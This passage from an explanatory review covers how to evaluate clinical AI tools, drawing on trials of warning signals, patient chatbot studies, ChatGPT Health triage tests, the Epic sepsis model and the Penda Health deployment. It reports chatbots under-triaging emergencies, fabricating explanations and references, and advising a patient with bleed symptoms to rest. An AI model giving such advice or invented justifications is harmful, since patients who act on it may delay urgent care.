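| Average confidence (3-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Wrong answers that chose the promoted option | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Both kinds of explanation raised students' confidence by about the same amount, so students could not use their confidence to tell when an explanation was misleading. On questions with the most persuasive misleading explanations, 82% of students chose the wrong option being promoted, compared with 42% on questions with less persuasive ones.

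The students had not yet begun their main clinical training, and 21% is about what guessing would give with five options per question. Correct explanations hardly helped, which is also odd. The questions may have been too hard for students to use the explanations. If so, the trial is weak evidence of how a qualified doctor would use them. Students in the misleading group also never saw a correct explanation, so the trial didn't test whether they could tell correct explanations from misleading ones.

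### Warning lights

General warnings seem to do little. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which this notice was ineffective with medical students. The notice appears on right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (2024) tested an exercise meant to help physicians judge how far to trust the AI. Their diagnoses were no more accurate, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%.

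A case-specific warning looks more promising. After their trial of flawed ChatGPT advice, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint. They randomised 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Both groups worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

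The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group first saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to give them realistic expectations. They then saw each recommendation with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal, both based on the average assessment of three language models from different families. Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The group shown the accuracy information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

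This is good evidence that warnings can help physicians under these conditions, although the benefit could be anywhere from slight to large. The physicians received the traffic light and the accuracy figure together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The overall score also combines cases with and without errors, so a gain on the flawed cases could hide some loss on the others if red or amber lights made physicians doubt good advice.

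Planted errors may also be unusually easy for the traffic light to catch. If a researcher makes a correct recommendation wrong, three other models that get the answer right have a good chance of flagging the error. The other models are more likely to share the errors that ChatGPT makes by itself, so more of those would get a green light.

A green light on a wrong answer could be worse than no light. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs. Without a light, clinicians accept 30 of those errors, or 60%. With a light, they accept 20% of the errors marked red and 80% of the errors marked green.

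| Errors marked red | Accepted despite red | Accepted with green | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 30 of 50 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| 15 of 50 | 3 | 28 | 31 |

At these acceptance rates, the light reduces accepted errors only if it turns red for more than a third of the wrong outputs. If it also turns red for 10% of the 950 correct outputs, clinicians will see 95 false alarms and may stop taking red seriously.

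### Citations and links to the record

A link to a source lets readers check a claim against something other than the model's own words. *When Clinical AI Hallucinates or Appears To* (Sun and Sun, 2026), a case study by a Lancaster University researcher and a senior general practitioner in Shenzhen, China, shows why this matters. The GP recorded his use of a hospital AI assistant, which he said was based on DeepSeek, for three months, and the paper analyses three cases.

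In one case, the doctors were deciding whether a patient had an inflamed spinal cord or a disorder that causes blood clots. The assistant justified its answer with a specific MRI finding but didn't show where the finding came from. The GP didn't remember it from the radiology reports and took it for a hallucination, but later found similar wording in a neurologist's note.

The same lack of sources can cause the opposite mistake. If a tool combines scan reports, colleagues' opinions and its own guesses in one paragraph, a reader may take a guess for a fact from the chart. Sun and Sun propose linking each important claim to a passage in the record and labelling the type of source, such as a radiology report or a consultation note, with a separate label for the model's inferences. They did not test this design, and one doctor's experience can't show how common either mistake is.

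Consumer chatbots sometimes invent references, and a real source may not support the claim it is cited for. A source can also support the claim but be wrong, such as an outdated note listing "no known allergies". A tester should score these three failures separately, because software can check that a document exists much more easily than a clinician can judge whether it is right. Citations also don't show the reader what an answer has left out.

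Checking takes time. The GP searched notes, reread reports and consulted specialists, and Sun and Sun describe this as a shift from clinical reasoning to auditing. Checking 20 linked claims in a summary at 30 seconds each takes ten minutes. Most clinicians will probably open only a few links, so it matters which ones they choose. A reader may also trust a claim more because it has a link, even without opening the link. A test should therefore record which links clinicians open and compare how often they accept wrong claims with and without links.

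### A test protocol for any signal

1. **Write down what the signal should do.** For example, "a red light means that the clinician checks the dose before signing". Without an intended action, nobody can say whether the signal worked.
2. **Check whether it separates right from wrong.** Run the tool on cases that resemble its real work and have clinicians score the outputs without seeing the signal. Report the share of wrong outputs and the share of right outputs that it flags, with separate figures for major errors. Use the tool's natural errors here, and report planted ones separately. If the two shares are about equal, stop.
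3. **Fix the threshold.** Choose it on one set of cases and confirm it on new ones.
4. **Randomise the readers.** One group sees no signal and another sees the real one. A third sees the same signals attached to cases at random. If random signals help as much as real ones, the benefit comes from general caution.
5. **Include all four combinations.** Readers should see right and wrong outputs, each with reassuring and warning signals. Report how often they accept each combination.
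6. **Measure more than the final decision.** Record time, links opened and the reader's confidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reread mammograms with AI and changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings, but their classification in only 9.7%. Nobody reread the images without AI, so the second look may explain some of this.
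7. **Weight the results by how common each combination is in practice.** Repeat the test when the vendor changes the tool, the signal or any model behind it.

Wrong outputs with a reassuring signal are the most important to test and usually the hardest to collect. If a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and its confidence light flags 60% of those errors, 1,000 outputs will contain only about 20 wrong ones with a green light. A tester who wants 60 of them would have to score about 3,000 outputs, or start with the kinds of cases where the tool fails most often.

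## How should tools be tested when patients use them directly?

When a patient asks a chatbot about her symptoms at home, she decides what to mention, reads the answer without a clinician and chooses what to do next. A test that scores only the answer misses most of these steps. HealthBench, for example, can measure whether a chatbot's replies include advice to call an ambulance for chest pain, but not whether a patient would call one. Tests of patient tools should therefore measure what people do after using them.

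### The Oxford study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the right level of care for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios also contained irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

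The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Each group produced 600 responses.

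| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using those models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Significantly better than participants using models | No significant difference from participants using models |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users. If the model users named one in a third of cases, the control group would have done so in about 47%. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

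The scoring may explain part of the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favours long answers. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model working alone may well have named more. The question about level of care allowed only one choice, and the gap there was smaller, at about 12 percentage points or slightly more.

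Bean and colleagues say on their project website that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The results support this for naming conditions, but show no clear difference either way for choosing the level of care.

Participants did not seem to notice the problem. GPT-4o users were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes.

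The models are now old, as an OpenAI spokesperson told OPB in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). The spokesperson also said that the company had since addressed some of the concerns. That may be true, but the old models already did far better alone than with users, so a higher score for a new model working alone wouldn't show that people do better with it.

### Where the right answer got lost

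The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations with participants, compared with 91% to 99% when the models received the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person whose scenario described gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

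Participants also left out correct conditions that the models had suggested, naming a relevant condition about half as often as the models did. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were right, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". Laypeople in the dermatology study similarly followed wrong advice more often when it came with a written explanation.

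Leaving out one detail can change the advice a patient gets. Two participants asked GPT-4o about the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

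Sudden onset is a classic sign of such a bleed, but a patient can't be expected to know that, and a doctor would have asked. The symptoms in the less complete description can also mean meningitis, so they alone made the advice to lie down dangerous. As with an incomplete chart, the tool should have asked for the missing fact or given advice that was safe either way. GPT-4o's answers vary from run to run, so one pair of conversations doesn't prove that the word "suddenly" changed the advice.

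### Can simulated patients replace real participants?

Recruiting more than a thousand people is slow and expensive, while a language model can simulate the patient in thousands of conversations overnight. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o in place of the human participants. They gave it each scenario and told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use simple language and not invent symptoms. GPT-4o then consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario, for a total of 300 conversations.

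The simulated patients did better than the real participants, choosing the right level of care in 57.3% of cases and naming a relevant condition in 60.7%. Their scores were also poor predictors of which scenarios real people would find difficult. If simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real participants scored only 2 to 3 points higher on average for the level of care, and the scores for naming conditions were unrelated. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never, while real people varied.

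These comparisons used ten scenarios and one simulator, so they don't rule out a better simulator. GPT-4o had no instructions to forget things, describe pain vaguely or ignore half of a reply, and a simulator with such instructions might behave more like a person. Its developer would have to show that by comparing it with real participants, preferably on scenarios that weren't used to design it.

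Simulated patients are still useful early in development. If a tool misses a heart attack even when a simulated patient describes every symptom clearly, developers can find that fault without recruiting anyone. But a tool that does well with simulated patients also needs testing with real ones.

### The ChatGPT Health triage study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team led from Mount Sinai in New York began testing it (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). The team used 30 scenarios, each written once with objective findings such as vital signs and laboratory results and once without. They ran each of the 60 cases in 16 variants, which produced 960 responses. The variants differed in the patient's race, the patient's gender,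 whether the case included a comment that might sway the tool, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care.

The tool had to choose one of four urgency levels: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department immediately. Three physicians set the correct answers. For half the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

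News reports focused on the finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. That was 33 of 64 responses, all from two scenarios: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. The researchers later added four textbook emergencies, and the tool recognised all four.

| Scenario | Under-triaged, with objective findings | Under-triaged, symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
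| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The rate across all six scenarios was 33 in 192, or 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% is a good estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies in general, because the researchers chose the scenarios and 16 variants of one asthma attack are not 16 different patients. A peer reviewer raised the same objection in the review file published with Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper. In twelve other scenarios, including suspected appendicitis, either C or D was accepted, so a delay of a day or two couldn't count as an error.

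The errors are worrying because they sound reasonable. In the ketoacidosis case, the tool identified the condition but treated the patient's stable vital signs as a reason to wait. In the asthma case, it treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* quotes Ramaswamy as saying that the tool struggled when "the danger is not immediately obvious".

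The tool also over-triaged patients who could have stayed at home in 65% of responses. Including objective findings reduced the rate from 95% to 34%. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), the tool did not tell any patients without an emergency to go to the emergency department, so the over-triage would mostly have led to unnecessary appointments.

The researchers also checked whether a banner offering crisis help appeared for patients with suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had identified a method, it appeared in all 16 responses without objective findings and in none of the 16 with them. A developer who tested only the version without findings could easily have concluded that the banner worked. The researchers tested seven such scenarios in two versions each. Of the 14 versions, the banner appeared every time in two, sometimes in two and never in ten.

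### OpenAI's objection and a replication

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in real use. Medical Economics reports the company's argument that it designed the tool for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions, while the study asked for a single recommendation from a single message. The prompt did forbid follow-up questions, since it told the tool to choose a letter even if it would usually ask for more information.

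Ramaswamy and colleagues answered similar criticism from reviewers by arguing that their cases were complete and well organised, so the tool would be unlikely to do better with real patients' messages. The Oxford transcripts partly support this argument, because they show that people leave out important symptoms. But a tool that can ask questions may recover some of those details, and having to choose a letter may itself change the tool's advice.

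In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the format using one standard variant of each of the original 60 cases. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two language models scored the free-text answers.

| Format | All cases correct | Emergencies under-triaged |
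|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free-text answer | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free-text answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, answer as a letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The format barely changed overall accuracy, but the rate of missed emergencies varied threefold. With the patient's wording and free-text answers, every under-triaged response received a C, although the advice was to be seen the same day. The scale has no letter for the advice the models typically gave in the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, which was to check blood sugar and ketones, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them.

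A clinician who reviewed two of these answers considered them safe, but the plan works only if the patient takes the readings and understands them. The Oxford participants often failed to use much simpler advice, so conditional plans like this one need testing with real people.

The replication doesn't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, which it couldn't test because the product was unavailable in the researchers' region. Given the original prompt for the asthma case with objective findings, the six models it did test chose the emergency department in all 12 responses. In the original study's data, ChatGPT Health answered the same prompt with C, not the emergency department, so the format alone can't explain its answer. The disagreement is also partly medical, because the Mount Sinai team considered the patient's test results a sign of impending respiratory failure, while the replication's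 clinician did not agree that the asthma cases required the emergency department.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues blamed the format more strongly in an earlier version of their replication. That version used 17 new scenarios that language models had written under a physician's direction. In one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose emergency care in 0 of 25 attempts with lettered options but recommended it in all 25 free-text attempts. On the original cases, free text from patients lowered accuracy slightly, and the researchers withdrew the general claim that natural conversation restores performance. Testers therefore can't assume that either format will produce higher scores, and should report results from both.

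One proposed test lets the tool ask questions and answers them from a fixed script. If the tool asks a patient with diabetes for her blood sugar, it gets the same reading every time, and the tester scores the advice that follows. The opening messages could come from real people, such as the participants in the Oxford study, whose conversations are public. Their messages would preserve some of the omissions that a doctor writing a case would never think to make.

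Tests that score only the triage answer can miss a bad explanation. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT Health had the highest triage accuracy of the systems tested, 84.6%, but that 69.2% of its explanations contained substantial fabrication. Fabrication matters more when a patient uses the tool than when the tool is scored on an exam, because the patient may remember the invented explanation and repeat it to a doctor.

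### When the question invites a wrong answer

Patients also ask chatbots about treatments they have read about online, and some of their questions assume something false. In a study published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts on each topic rated the answers. HealthDay (2026) reports that 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic.

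The rates were fairly similar across chatbots, with Grok the highest at 58% and ChatGPT at 52%, according to ScienceAlert. Only two questions led to a refusal, and no chatbot reliably produced a fully accurate list of references.

These figures are for the model versions publicly available in February 2025. The researchers designed the prompts to push the models towards misinformation or inadvisable treatment (Patient Safety Learning, 2026), so the 49.6% is not the share of ordinary health questions that get a bad answer.

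Patients may ask questions with a false premise without meaning to trick the software, so testing with such questions reflects some real use. For example, a man who has just read that a stem cell clinic can repair his knee may ask which clinic is best. To estimate how often patients get bad answers, testers would need to know how common such questions are. They could take a random sample of real questions, with the users' consent, and count those with a false premise. They could then ask each of those questions again in neutral wording to see how much the premise changes the answer.

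### What one poisoning can establish

A case report can show harm that a test with imaginary patients cannot. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history, but within a day he began hallucinating and tried to escape. For three months, he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide that he bought online after consulting ChatGPT. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. He recovered during a three-week stay in hospital.

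The laboratory result leaves little doubt about the poisoning, but ChatGPT's role is much less certain. The doctors never saw the conversation and inferred from the dates that the man had used version 3.5 or 4.0. He said he had read that bromide can replace chloride, though according to the report this was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. Without the conversation, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT recommended eating bromide, gave a correct chemical fact that he misapplied, or gave a warning that he ignored.

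The doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride and also got an answer that included bromide. The answer included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account more believable because it shows that the model could produce such an answer, but it doesn't show what answer he received. He was already determined to remove chloride from his diet and might have found bromide some other way.

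A single case also can't show how often such harm occurs, since nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm. It is most useful as a source of new test cases. A tester could ask a current tool what can replace chloride, first without context and then after mentioning a diet, and check whether it finds out what the substance is for before naming bromide.

### Compared with what?

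Defenders of patient chatbots argue that they should be compared with what people would otherwise rely on, which is often a web search, a relative's opinion or nothing. This is a good argument, because a tool that makes mistakes can still help someone who has no better source. OPB reports that doctors who study AI see value in patients using it for their health despite concerns about its accuracy. But a developer who makes this argument should measure how well people do without the chatbot.

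Suppose 1,000 people have symptoms that need urgent care. In this invented example, 44% seek it after using a chatbot, while 45% would do so after a web search and 80% after phoning a nurse. Those who wait get no urgent care.

| What the 1,000 people would otherwise do | Get urgent care without the chatbot | Get urgent care with it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 search, 400 wait, 100 call a nurse | 305 | 440 |
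| 500 search, 100 wait, 400 call a nurse | 545 | 440 |

The same chatbot helps the first group and harms the second. Even in the first group, it would harm some of the people who would have called a nurse. A complete comparison would also count people who seek urgent care they don't need.

The Oxford control group is a useful comparison because its members used sources people actually have. Those included the NHS website, which is free and generally reliable, and people elsewhere may have worse alternatives. The study also had no group that answered without help, so it can't show whether either a chatbot or a search is better than nothing.

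AI-generated summaries in search results were still uncommon at the time of the Oxford study. A control group told to search the web today may read a language model's answer at the top of the page, so testers need to record which sources participants used.

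## What should be shown in a hospital or clinic before a tool affects care?

A tool that does well on written cases can still fail in a particular hospital, which has its own patients, abbreviations and screens. A hospital can look for these failures in stages and let the tool influence care only in the later ones. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, proposed such phases, modeled on drug and device trials.

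Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI assistant that reads the chart and drafts the list of medicines a patient takes home. A typical plausible error would be listing a blood thinner that the doctors stopped on the second day. The rules in the last column are examples, and a hospital should set its own rules before it sees any results.

| Step | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can't reveal | Example of a rule |
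|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and hazard list | Foreseeable ones, such as a stopped drug that reappears | Those nobody thought of | Start testing only when every serious hazard has a planned check |
| Test on past local records | Those caused by local abbreviations, drugs and patients | Those caused by later changes in the records; whether staff notice | Proceed if 300 lists contain no dangerous error; otherwise fix the fault and use 300 new ones |
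| Silent trial | Those that occur with current patients and live data | Those that staff would accept | Stop if major errors are twice as common as on past records |
| Simulation with the actual staff and screens | Those that staff miss, including planted ones | Rare ones; lapses after months of routine use | Proceed if staff catch at least as many planted errors as in lists written by colleagues |
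| Limited pilot | Those caused by delays, workarounds and real workload | Rare harms; whether care is better than without the tool | Pause after any serious harm to which the tool may have contributed |
| Controlled trial | A rise or fall in errors of care overall | Very rare harms; errors that leave no trace in the data | Expand only if errors fall and the results rule out a meaningful rise in harm |

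A hospital may also have to go back a step. If the vendor replaces the underlying model during the pilot, for example, the hospital should at least repeat the test on past records.

### Hazards and local records

A statement of intended use names the users, the patients and what the users will do with the output. "Ward pharmacists check each draft before an adult goes home" is specific enough to test. The hazard list then sets out how the tool could harm someone when used this way, what safeguard should prevent each harm, and how the hospital will check that the safeguard works.

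Some hazards are so local that a list is likely to miss them. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, introduced an assistant called AI Consult in 2024. Clinicians could click a button to get GPT-4o's feedback on a visit. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* that the model expanded the abbreviation "FGC" to "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although lower readings are normal at the city's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

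Two record reviews of the same tool show how much the results can depend on the reviewers. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an early audit in which Penda's own quality team found no unsafe output in 100 randomly chosen visits, though one visit had too little documentation to assess. Agweyu and colleagues' panel of trained physicians later reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), 37 of which raised major safety concerns.

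If 7.8% of outputs were also harmful during the audit, the chance of finding no harmful outputs in 99 visits would be about 1 in 3,000. The chance of finding no major concerns would be about 8%. The audit team therefore probably used a stricter definition of "unsafe", missed some problems, or saw a somewhat different mix of outputs. The definition mattered because the audit gave Penda's leaders confidence when they decided to develop the tool further.

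The panel found hallucinations in 50 visits, so at least 65 of the 115 harmful outputs contained none. The most common problems were unsuitable drugs and omitted diagnoses that the clinician needed to consider. The panel judged that clinicians had adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in another 42.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis warning system before independent researchers had published a large test of it. In sepsis, the body damages its own organs in response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, released the system, its first sepsis model, in 2018. The model gives each patient a risk score.

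Accuracy claims for such models usually use the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the same model across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

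Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis. A member of the Michigan team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). A hospital therefore needs to know which definition a vendor's performance figure uses. It also needs to measure the tool's performance itself, because external tests of the first version of Epic's model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

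Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems after the systems had switched to this version. To compare the sites, they chose a cutoff score at each one that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

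| Site | AUC | Score that catches 60% | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. But a hospital can't copy another hospital's alert cut-off. With Emory's cut-off of 37, Michigan would have caught far fewer sepsis cases. At every site, at least 74% of the flagged patients did not develop sepsis.

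The excluded patients met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, when Epic recommends ignoring the model's scores. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching only about 42% of all sepsis cases.

The new model's alerts were live during the study, while the old model ran unseen in the background. This complicates the comparison because the study's definition of sepsis depended partly on whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompted those orders could help a flagged patient meet the definition. The rate of sepsis stayed the same after the switch, so the effect was probably small, but a fully silent test would have avoided it.

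As of August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the original model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

### Silent trials

In a *silent trial*, a tool runs on live patient data, but the people giving care don't see its output. *The silent trial* (2022) describes one for a model that predicts whether a blockage is causing a baby's swollen kidney. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 during development to 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent trial.

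The researchers traced the failure to changes in the babies' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys affected by blockages, and the image format. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. A clinician who saw only one confident prediction at a time would have had little chance of noticing the failure or its causes.

A silent trial can't show whether patients do better, because the tool doesn't affect their care. *AI as an intervention* (2025) suggests measuring something closely related to the outcome instead. For the medication assistant, a pharmacist could compare each hidden draft with the list the patient took home and investigate every difference, since the human-written list may also be wrong.

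Researchers have not agreed on how to run a silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a review that found that terms and reporting varied widely and that there was no formal guidance. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026), an ethics board in the United States must decide whether the tool is a medical device before a silent trial begins.

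Penda is a large, recent example involving a language model, although it was part of a controlled study and not a separate earlier stage. In January 2025, Penda replaced its assistant with a version that automatically checks the record as the clinician types. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red pop-up must be acknowledged. For the 49 clinicians without access, who handled 18,990 visits, the software ran in "shadow mode", which recorded the alerts but hid them.

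In this hidden group, the final alert was red in about 40% of visits, so Penda could estimate the workload the alerts would create. Physicians also rated a sample of visits for errors without seeing the alerts. The table combines visits with hidden and visible alerts.

| Final alert in the category | Errors in history | Errors in choice of tests | Errors in diagnosis | Errors in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
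| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours tracked the physicians' ratings for history, diagnosis and treatment, but were unrelated to their ratings for tests. A hospital that found this in a silent trial would have a good reason to leave out the alerts on tests. The green ticks are more worrying, because physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits marked with a green tick.

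Hiding the output also raises an ethical problem. A young adult with chest pain and a rapid heartbeat died after a visit in the group where output was hidden, and the tool had raised several red alerts that nobody could see. Staff can't act on every alert from an unproven tool, particularly one that flags 40% of visits. But a hospital can decide in advance which outputs are urgent enough for a senior clinician to review the same day, and record each time that happens.

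### Simulation and pilot

Some faults appear only when real users try the tool. An early version of Penda's automatic assistant checked the visit when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it awkward to take back. Acknowledging a red alert also triggered a new check of unfinished notes, which produced another red alert. Penda fixed both faults before the launch.

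Clinicians also kept waiting for warnings when none were coming, so Penda added the green tick. This solved the problem, but the error rates for the ticks suggest that they may also give false reassurance. A simulation with planted errors could show whether they do.

Penda gave half of its clinicians access on 30 January 2025 and treated the first month as a trial period. Observers who sat with clinicians found problems that testing had not revealed. The software had become slow because so many people were using it at once, and its advice arrived too late. Penda's engineers reduced the average delay to under three seconds.

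During that month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a check of the baby's breathing. Red alerts were not reliably visible at the time, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. A pilot should confirm that warnings appear on the screen before anyone relies on them.

Penda's managers also noticed that clinicians who could see the alerts ended visits with a red alert unresolved about as often as those who couldn't. The managers responded by coaching clinicians and telling each one how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

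This measure rewards clinicians for clearing alerts, which they can do by following good advice, following bad advice or rewording the note. Penda had reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, so most of the change was probably for the better. A hospital that ranks its staff this way should also count how often they accept wrong alerts, because the ranking may otherwise encourage automation bias.

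### The Penda Health study

Korom and colleagues compared the two groups from 1 March to 18 April 2025, after the trial period. Penda had in effect randomised clinicians within each of 15 clinics, giving 57 of them access to the alerts. Most were clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Across the whole rollout, the groups had 20,589 and 18,990 visits, which add up to slightly fewer than the paper's headline figure of 39,849.

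To judge errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They didn't know which clinicians had used AI or that the study was about AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
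|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 13.9 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The raters therefore still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with AI support. During the first month, before the coaching, the reductions in both kinds of error were much smaller and not statistically significant.

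The physician raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with a kappa of only 0.22 for treatment and 0.23 for diagnosis. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups, so it doesn't explain the result. A bigger concern is that the raters saw only the records. The tool prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes were about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement, particularly for history, may therefore be in the writing rather than the care.

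The same design makes plausible errors hard to detect. If the assistant suggests a wrong diagnosis that fits the note and the clinician accepts it, a physician who reads the note may well agree with it. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters. The raters were blinded, which limits any bias from OpenAI's involvement in selecting them.

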